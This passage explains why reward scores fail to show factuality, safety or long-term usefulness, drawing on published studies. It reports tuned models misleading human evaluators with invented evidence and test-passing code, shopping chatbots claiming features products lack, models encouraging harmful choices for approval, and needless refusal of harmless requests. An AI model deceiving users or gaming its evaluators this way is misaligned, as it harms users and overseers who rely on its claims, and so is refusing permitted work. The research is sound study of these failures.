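If the two scorers' errors are unrelated, the second scorer shows the true gain of 1.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it shows a gain of 2.0, and if they are identical, it shows 2.5, the same as the first scorer.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn from the same raters' mistakes and have the same gaps in their data. They can all pick up the same length bias, for example. They have even more in common if they start from the same language model. Training isn't perfectly repeatable, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found when they retrained small reward models, so a second reward model will correct some of the first one's random errors. But a second model, or an average of several, is much less likely to correct errors that come from the data.

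Sahoo and Shenk's legal study had a similar problem with a diagnostic score. They designed it to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but calculated it from citations, jargon and length, the same features the training proxy used. Length dominated the score. After training, almost every response scored near the maximum, so the diagnostic could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

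If a second reward model shows no gain, that is a useful warning even when both models were trained on the same data. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake. Touvron and colleagues' second reward model was a better check on Llama 2 because it was trained on public datasets instead of Meta's own comparisons. However, even separate groups of raters can share a preference for long or confident answers.

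## Why does a high score not show that a model is factual?

A reward model usually scores an answer from the prompt and the answer alone, and it was trained on the judgments of raters who often didn't check the facts. A false claim that is fluent, specific and plausible can therefore score as well as a true one. When a tuned model's mean score rises, its answers may contain more true claims or more claims of every kind, or they may only be more convincingly written.

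### What the scorer has to go on

Suppose a user asks when a little-known chemist was born, and two answers differ only in the year. The reward model can't look up the date, so it can tell the right answer from the wrong one only if the language model it was built from learned the date in its own training. The high factuality scores that Malik and colleagues reported for the best reward models suggest that this is enough for many facts. For obscure facts, a reward model has little to rely on except features that often go with accuracy, such as detail and a confident tone.

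Training corrects this only if the raters knew or checked the facts. Raters who can't tell which year is right will either choose at random, which teaches the reward model nothing about dates, or choose the more detailed answer, which teaches it to reward detail. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) treats this mismatch between preference and factuality as a fault in the training data and adds true-or-false factuality labels to DPO to correct for it.

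Checking facts requires a different kind of tool from a reward model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which Chen and colleagues cut to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

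### Truth, support and willingness to abstain

A claim is true if it matches the world, and supported if it follows from a particular source. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is supported but false, and correcting the mistake would make the summary true but unsupported. The invented material in InstructGPT's answers was unsupported, but not necessarily false.

A correct final answer can rest on unsupported claims. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) therefore splits a model's reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports each one. The training reward combines these results with a reward for the right answer.

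A model can also avoid a false claim by admitting that it doesn't know. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is c points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and not answering earns 0, the expected score from guessing is above zero only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing better than not answering. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75%. A preference score has no stated penalty. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a direct wrong answer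 to a hedged one, which encourages guessing.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that its size controlled the trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Models that abstain too rarely are often overconfident as well. *CalibraRL* (2026) found an average gap of 0.318, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. A reward for correctness alone scores these the same as wrong answers given with low confidence. *CalibraRL* also checked for the opposite fault, where a model says "I don't know" to a question that it usually gets right on other attempts. A test of abstention therefore has to count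 the correct answers lost as well as the wrong answers avoided.

### A short accurate answer or a long informative one

Suppose two models answer the same question, and a fact-checker counts the claims.

| Answer | Correct claims | False claims | Precision (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Long | 22 | 8 | 73% |

The long answer has more than twice as many correct claims as the short one, but eight times as many false ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. If each correct claim adds 1 point and each false claim subtracts c points, the short answer scores 9 − c and the long one 22 − 8c. The scores are equal when c is 13/7, or about 1.9. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, who will check them anyway, might set c lower than that and want the long answer. For a reader looking up drug interactions, c should be far higher.

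Suppose a reward model scores the long answer 1 point higher, which predicts that 73% of raters would prefer it. The score doesn't show why they would. They might notice the eight errors and accept them for the extra information, or they might not notice them.

The difference can reverse the raters' choice. Suppose raters subtract 3 points for each false claim they notice. If they caught every error, they would give the short answer 6 points and the long one −2. If they catch only a quarter of the errors and mistake the rest for correct claims, they give the short answer 9 points and the long one 22. They would prefer the short answer only if they caught more than 71% of the errors.

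Precision alone is a poor replacement for the preference score, because an answer with a single correct claim gets 100%. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only for precision learned to write much shorter answers. Rewarding the number of correct claims as well leaves another loophole. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. They settled on a reward with three parts:

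F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and general quality. For the two answers above, the precision part is 0.82 for the short one and 0.71 for the long one, and the natural logarithms are 2.30 and 3.14. If the judge rates both equally, the long answer scores higher whenever λ is above 0.13. The developer still has to choose λ, but other people can see that choice and object to it, whereas nobody chose the similar trade-off in a reward model.

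### Preference tuning and the number of false claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted claims before and after preference tuning. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then used DPO to make it follow instructions better. The SFT model graded its own answers, so the scorer was an LLM judge, not a reward model trained on human comparisons. After DPO, GPT-4 preferred the new answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time.

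The researchers then measured factuality with FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports, averaged over answers. The last column of the table shows the penalty per false claim at which the extra correct claims would exactly offset the extra false ones, calculated as in the example above.

| Prompts | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer | FActScore | Break-even cost |
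|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7 → 42.3 | 0.4 |
| 241 factual requests from Alpaca Eval | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6 → 41.6 | 1.1 |
| 141 requests from FAVA | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4 → 52.9 | 6.9 |

On biographies, the tuned model added more than two false claims for every correct one, so almost any reader would call the result worse. On the FAVA requests, it added about seven correct claims for every false one, which many readers would welcome. FActScore still fell there because it gives every answer equal weight, regardless of length. Across all the FAVA claims pooled together, the share that is correct rose from 45% to 51%. The FActScore changes are only 1.5 to 3 points, so their direction is less certain than the growth in the number of claims.

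Lin and colleagues also trained a version with SFT data chosen to avoid teaching unfamiliar facts and a separate factuality reward that applied only to requests that call for facts. On biographies, it had a FActScore of 47.9, compared with 42.3 for the ordinary tuned model. It made slightly more correct claims (25.9) and clearly fewer false ones (28.5). But on general instructions, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the ordinary model's only 51.2% of the time, so comparing the two by win rate would have shown almost no difference.

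Even when a scorer correctly ranks training pairs by factuality, training on them can make a model less factual. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of a search tool as the preferred answers and the model's own biographies as the rejected ones. The preferred answers were much more factual on average, but training on the pairs lowered the model's FActScore from 35.7 to 23.5. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning to state unfamiliar information, which it could not do reliably without the search tool. When they instead used FActScore to choose between the model's own answers, the score rose to 41.6.

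### When people approve wrong answers

Human approval can be misleading for the same reason as a reward score if people have too little time to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, QuALITY, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

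The researchers tuned models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models in turn, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for that task and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests.

For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and had people evaluate the original and tuned models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but the evaluators' judgements changed a great deal.

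| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the second row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. Their error rate rose by almost 16 points while approval rose by only 6, so they must have rejected more correct answers as well as approved more wrong ones. The added rejections account for roughly a third of the new errors.

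On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the tuned model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. In one programming case, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

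Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The language model trained on passages cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Because the language model usually could not find the right answer and the reward models could not check for it, training could improve little except persuasiveness. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

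Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with the full passage for both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. This time, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the full text made a large difference.

The original researchers replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, and their first author added that human judges in earlier work did not have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions the missing text. The critics have the stronger case here, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not withhold the passage from both models. The published effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary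 RLHF.

But the critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in that study had the passage and still approved most of the tuned models' wrong answers on the reading task. The new experiment also supports the basic explanation for factual errors in reward scores. Without the passage, the reward model could score an argument only on how it sounded. When the reward model and the language model both had the passage, training against a reward model built on ordinary preferences made the answers more accurate. Because the language model also gained the passage, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from better scoring.

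### Factuality rewards in newer models

Training other than preference tuning can also fail to make a model factual. On six sets of prompts requiring long factual answers, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B made unsupported claims at rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. They suspect the gaps arose because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code didn't target factuality, but the comparison can't separate this from other possible causes. All four models have successors, so the gaps may not hold for the newest systems.

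The paper's three-part reward lowered the rate of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the answers contained 23% more supported claims. An LLM judge still preferred the tuned model's answers to the starting model's more than half the time, so the gain in factuality didn't reduce general quality. Optimising partly for a judge's preference did no visible harm to factuality here, because the reward also included a direct check of the claims.

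The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Chen and colleagues trained the model with their fast version of VeriScore and tested it with the original, which they offer as partial evidence that the model had not merely adapted to one checker. But both versions extract claims and search for evidence in the same way, so they probably share some mistakes, and a check by people would be more independent.

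*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses separate rewards for factuality. Its preference reward model helps keep answers readable and generally good, and a length penalty discourages padding.

### LLM judges with the source in front of them

Giving a scorer the source helps, but the scorer may still misjudge whether the source supports an answer. Gehrmann tested this in October 2025 with SEAHORSE, a collection of human-rated summaries in several languages. He gave various LLM judges the human raters' instructions and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its article, meaning that the article supported it. He compared their results with those of a metric trained on SEAHORSE ratings.

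The trained metric had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, while the LLM judges' correlations ranged from about 0.42 to 0.50. The experiment measured support rather than truth. It also didn't test reward models that output a single number, so it doesn't show how well they would do.

The trained metric had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of ratings it had to predict, including any quirks of those raters. Gehrmann accepts that such quirks may have put the LLM judges at a disadvantage, and leaves open whether LLM judges have caught up with specialised metrics on this task. He still considers them useful where there are no ratings to train a specialised metric.

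Using two LLM judges would not have helped much. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries. The LLM judges matched the human ratings 70% to 74% of the time, and two judges with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only about 60% of summaries. To agree on 89%, both must have contradicted the human rating on at least a fifth of the summaries. Some of those ratings are probably wrong, since human raters agreed with each other on only 73% of summaries. But the two judges evidently make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a summary is supported.

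## Why does a high score not show that a model is safe?

A fine-tuned model's average reward score can rise while the model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests. A reward model usually combines helpfulness and harm in one number, so a gain in helpfulness can offset an increase in harm. A few very bad answers also have little effect on the average, and ordinary held-out prompts may not include any requests that elicit harmful behaviour.

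### An unknown exchange rate between help and harm

Suppose a reward model's scores follow the formula

score = helpfulness − k × harm

where k is the amount of helpfulness that makes up for one unit of harm. A detailed answer to a dangerous request has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 1, while a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.5 and no harm. If k is 2, the dangerous answer scores 1 and beats the refusal. If k is 3, it scores 0 and loses. As with the penalty for a false claim, the raters' choices set k implicitly, and someone reading the evaluation sees only the total.

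In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference between answers. When the crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement in the overall preferences therefore probably came from crowdworkers weighing helpfulness against safety differently.

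### Ten harmful answers in a thousand

Suppose model A gives 990 good answers that score +1.5 and 10 harmful ones that score −4. Its mean is

(990 × 1.5 − 10 × 4) / 1,000 = 1.445

Model B gives 1,000 harmless answers that all score +1.4, so model A has the higher mean. A would still have the higher mean if 18 of its answers were harmful instead of ten. The ten harmful answers would have to score −8.5 on average to bring A's mean down to B's. The win rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because A outscores B on 99% of the prompts.

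In this example, the reward model correctly scored the harmful answers 5.5 points below the others, but averaging the scores hid the difference. Better help elsewhere might justify ten rude answers in 1,000, but not ten answers that help someone hurt people. Safety therefore needs a gate, a minimum standard that no gain on another measure can offset.

Counting the answers below a threshold would reveal the ten failures here, but in practice a threshold can miss many unsafe answers, as Llama 2's did.

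### What a test without failures allows

Most people don't ask a chatbot for anything dangerous. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a model complies with half of those, it has about a 90% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 200 ordinary prompts.

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test without failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

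p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 show that it is below 0.3%. At 0.3%, a service that received a million similar requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only 55% of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.55n), or about 0.55% for 1,000 trials. The trials must also be independent, so 1,000 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 1,000 different requests. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it provides little evidence of how the model would respond to a user who keeps changing a request until the model complies.

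Researchers use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model. Dai and colleagues added red-teaming from their second round of training onwards, and found prompts that exposed weaknesses their original set had missed. Their automatic safety classifier correctly judged 95.6% of test answers in the first round and 84.5% in the second. The newer prompts may have been harder to judge, in which case the first figure overstated the classifier's accuracy.

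### Harmless training data can weaken safety

A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions will probably test it on more medical questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* that such a test can miss changes in how the model answers harmful questions. They fine-tuned three chat models on four datasets with no harmful content, then asked them 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 with an added attack, meaning text designed to get past a model's safety training. A judge model decided which answers were unsafe. They also had a language model rewrite three of the datasets as structured lists, and repeated the fine-tuning. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

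| Fine-tuning data | Plain harmful questions | Questions with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Medical answers | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medical answers, reformatted | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.7% | 36.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Science and mathematics, reformatted | 1.5% | 32.2% |
| Questions about Singapore | 4.1% | 29.0% |

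After training on science and mathematics, the model did slightly better on plain harmful questions but much worse under attack. A researcher who asked only the plain questions would conclude that the model was as safe as before. The results also differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 94% of the attack questions before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the same science data raised its rate of unsafe answers to plain questions from 16% to 47%.

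A small change to the fine-tuning data made Llama-3 much less safe. About 15% of the Singapore answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". Li and colleagues removed those phrases from a version of the dataset rewritten as plain paragraphs, then fine-tuned the model again. The share of its answers to plain harmful questions that were unsafe rose from 3.1% to 39.3%. A reward score averaged over questions about Singapore would probably not reveal this increase.

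The researchers then had five reward models score the original and reformatted training answers. Reformatting had usually led to safer models, so they reasoned that a reliable reward model should score the reformatted answers higher. This table shows how often each reward model scored them lower.

| Reward model | Medical | Python | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59% | 81% | 51% |
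| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 61% | 40% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 86% | 92% | 62% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 78% | 88% | 45% |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 8% | 3% | 50% |

InternLM2, which came closest to the expected pattern on two of the three datasets, had the lowest RewardBench score of the five.

Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reward models often fail to reflect human preferences about safety. That goes further than their evidence. They collected no human safety ratings, so the percentages in the table don't measure how often reward models disagree with people. Both versions of an answer were harmless, and a reward model scores how good an answer is, which need not predict what happens to a language model trained on it. Some of the low scores were also deserved. For example, one prompt asked for a line of Python that squares a list of numbers, and the reformatted answer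 worked out the squares by hand.

Another experiment was more favourable to the reward models. For each of the five, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 on the 4,000 medical answers it scored highest and, separately, on the 4,000 it scored lowest. The high-scoring answers produced the safer model every time. So the scores carried some information about safety, but not enough to replace a safety test of the tuned model.

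### How well reward models recognise harm

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a scorer can tell safer answers from more harmful ones. Its harmlessness part has 1,021 prompts, mostly from real conversations, in which users tried to get harmful answers. Fourteen language models answered them, and GPT-4 graded the answers. RewardBench 2's safety category mainly tests whether a scorer marks down compliance with a harmful request, but RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless and one is better.

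| Scorer | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 81.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 56.2% | 54.5% | 35.1% |

In the best-of-n test, a scorer gets credit only if it scores the best answer in a list above every worse one. Eurus matches GPT-4o on helpfulness but trails it by 12 points on harmlessness pairs, so a reward model's accuracy on helpfulness is a poor guide to how well it recognises harm.

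Even the harmlessness figures are averages over 12 kinds of harm. The leading scorers did well on non-violent crime and specialised advice. On sexual topics, some were more than 70% accurate and others did worse than guessing. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on only 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs they checked, so an accuracy of 80% may be close to the most that the test can measure. GPT-4o may also score higher because its judgements resemble those of GPT-4, its predecessor.

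Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten scorers, and take it as a sign of a trade-off. Selecting the top ten may have produced much of this correlation, since a scorer that is weak on one quality can only reach the top ten by being strong on the other. Across all 19 scorers in the published results, the two rankings correlate positively, at about 0.7. Scorers that are better at judging helpfulness are generally better at judging harmlessness too, but the best one for helpfulness may not be the best for harmlessness.

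### Separate scores for help and harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two models to avoid combining helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score with an unknown weighting. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings to give more harmful answers higher scores, and on the safety labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. This gives its scores a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide.

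The language model then trains towards this goal:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the algorithm maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

and adjusts λ as training proceeds. While the model breaks the limit, λ rises and harm costs more. Once the model meets the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The exchange rate still exists, but it follows from a safety limit that the developer has stated.

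The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, the human results imply that the final model's answer would beat the original's about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. GPT-4's results imply 80% and 82%. When the researchers instead trained on a single overall preference, GPT-4 judged that helpfulness improved notably but harmlessness improved much less.

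The limit applies to average cost, so rare failures can still go unnoticed. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a limit on every answer, but switched to an average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version. If 990 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of +5, the average is −0.94, which is below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a version with a stated level of confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another later method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

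### When users reward harmful encouragement

A model can also be safe with most users and harmful to a few. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, April 2026) describes training 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on simulated user approval. A language model played the users and predicted how satisfied they would be with each answer. Half the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as smoking to lose weight, or agreement with their politics. The other half were more cautious or open-minded. A second language model rated how far each answer encouraged the harm or took the user's political side, and the researchers measured the gap in ratings between the two groups.

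The effect of model size depended on the setting. When the chatbot acted as a life coach for people with continuing problems, larger models developed a smaller gap, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap. The correlation was +0.81 when a general chatbot advised people who were considering something harmful for the first time, and +0.72 on political questions. Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation, but the results came close to those of the life-coach setting only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval.

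The researchers tested safety training directly only in the life-coach setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful behaviour. So safety training helped in that setting, but the experiment doesn't show that it would help equally in the other two.

In the life-coach setting, the three largest of five Qwen1.5 models ended training with similar rewards but differed in safety. The 4-billion-parameter model finished with a larger gap than the two smallest models, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models remained much safer. All three had started with no gap, so testing them before training would not have identified the problem either. Most existing safety benchmarks also did not predict the gap, although a sycophancy test did in the general-advice setting.

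These users were simulated and the models were small, so the study can't show how often this happens with real users. The three researchers checked 150 answers, and the automatic judge ranked them about as consistently as a human rater did. However, in both advice settings it rated answers as less harmful than the researchers did.

### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

A model that refused every request would never give dangerous instructions, but it would be useless. Evaluations therefore need to measure both harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with, and needless refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose half the requests in a test are harmful and half are harmless. A model that helps with 10% of the harmful requests and all of the harmless ones handles 95% of the test correctly. So does a model that refuses all of the harmful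 requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The two models get the same combined score, although the first is dangerous and the second is merely annoying.

How often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones need to be measured separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (−0.03). The rate of refusing harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B complied with only 0.30% of harmful requests but refused 11.12% of harmless ones.

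Making a single model more cautious does often lower harmful compliance at the expense of more needless refusals. *OPIUM* (2026) tested a standard way of making Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse more, by changing its internal activity as it answers. Harmful compliance fell from 32.50% to 14.06%, but the share of harmless prompts with a full answer also fell, from 56.29% to 38.36%. This is consistent with the lack of correlation across models, because a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can have low rates of both harmful compliance and needless refusal.

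*RSI Arena* (2026) tested models that AI agents had trained for a task that did not mention safety. Three of them refused only 54% to 64% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for a reference model from NVIDIA. Another had the lowest risk on a separate safety test, but it refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for the reference model. The untrained base model also did well on the safety test, because it seldom gave a coherent answer.

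The harmless prompts have to be difficult enough to reveal unnecessary refusals. Models rarely refuse a request for a cake recipe, so XSTest, one of several benchmarks described in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), uses safe prompts that look risky. Grading harmful compliance also takes care, because an answer can begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous help. *Safety Game* (2025) explains that SORRY-Bench, a set of answers with human labels, counts such an answer as compliance. The SORRY-Bench labels don't record whether a refusal was useful, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. An LLM judge needs different instructions for safe and unsafe prompts. The instructions in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) penalise any compliance with an unsafe prompt and any unnecessary refusal of a safe one.

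## Why does a high score not show that a model is useful in the long run?

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a reward model learns which answers look useful on first reading. The average reward score can therefore rise because the model gives better advice or because its answers make readers too optimistic about what will follow. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't distinguish these two causes, because the reward model also scores those answers before anyone has acted on them.

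### Predicted value and value in hindsight

The worth of advice depends on what the user does with it and how that turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define a user's utility as the sum of the benefits that follow a conversation:

utility = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where r₀ is the benefit at the first step, r₁ the benefit at the next, and so on. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later benefits count.

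The predicted value of an answer is the utility that the user expects, given what they believe after reading it. Its value in hindsight is the utility averaged over the outcomes that are actually likely, whatever the answer led the user to believe. Someone who rates an answer immediately can only report its predicted value, and the answer can raise this value by changing the rater's expectations.

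Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to them, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot recommends a set that has a 20% chance of being 8K, but describes it so confidently that the shopper puts the chance at 90%. The predicted value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the value in hindsight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. If the chatbot had admitted that it couldn't confirm the resolution, the shopper might have bought nothing, and both values would be 0. Raters would prefer the confident answer, although it leaves the shopper worse off. Asking more raters wouldn't help, because they would all read the same confident description.

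### An online shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated online shop. Each customer needed one particular feature, generally wanted the cheapest product that had it, and chose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of every product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about the features. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

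- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

In training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers. Each customer talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the service it preferred. Customers giving immediate feedback chose straight after the conversations. Those giving hindsight feedback first learned whether the product they had bought had the required feature. The researchers used 10,000 training comparisons to tune two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both by PPO with a reward model and by DPO.

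Tuning Llama-2-7B by PPO on immediate feedback raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered average utility to −0.71. The tuned chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With hindsight feedback, utility reached 0.18. With DPO, utility was −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for hindsight feedback. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

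The outcomes in the hindsight version were simulated too, but the simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had said. A false claim about a television could make the customer buy it without changing how good the simulated television was. This may explain why the method still worked, with a utility of 0.12 after PPO, when the much weaker Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B tuned by DPO. Each person read replies that one version had generated in advance and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second, hindsight rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

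| Feedback used in tuning | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, well within a standard error of about 0.14, so an evaluator using only those ratings would have judged the two chatbots equal. The hindsight ratings differ by more than a point. Customers of the chatbot tuned on immediate feedback would on average have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. Their immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with utility, so they gave little indication of which customers the chatbot had served well.

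The shop was artificial in ways that probably made the effect larger. The researchers told participants what they needed, and nobody spent their own money. Whether a purchase was good depended on one fact, which the customer couldn't check in a review or on the maker's website. The session took about five minutes, so participants gave their hindsight ratings minutes later, not after months of owning the product. The results are also less certain than 200 independent conversations would make them, because there were only ten shopping scenarios and everyone who used a given chatbot saw the same stored replies in each.

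The researchers checked the simulated customers used in training against people in only ten scenarios. In each, they asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred, and the majority always agreed with Llama-3.1-70B. Even with ten matches out of ten, the true agreement rate could be as low as 74%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals.

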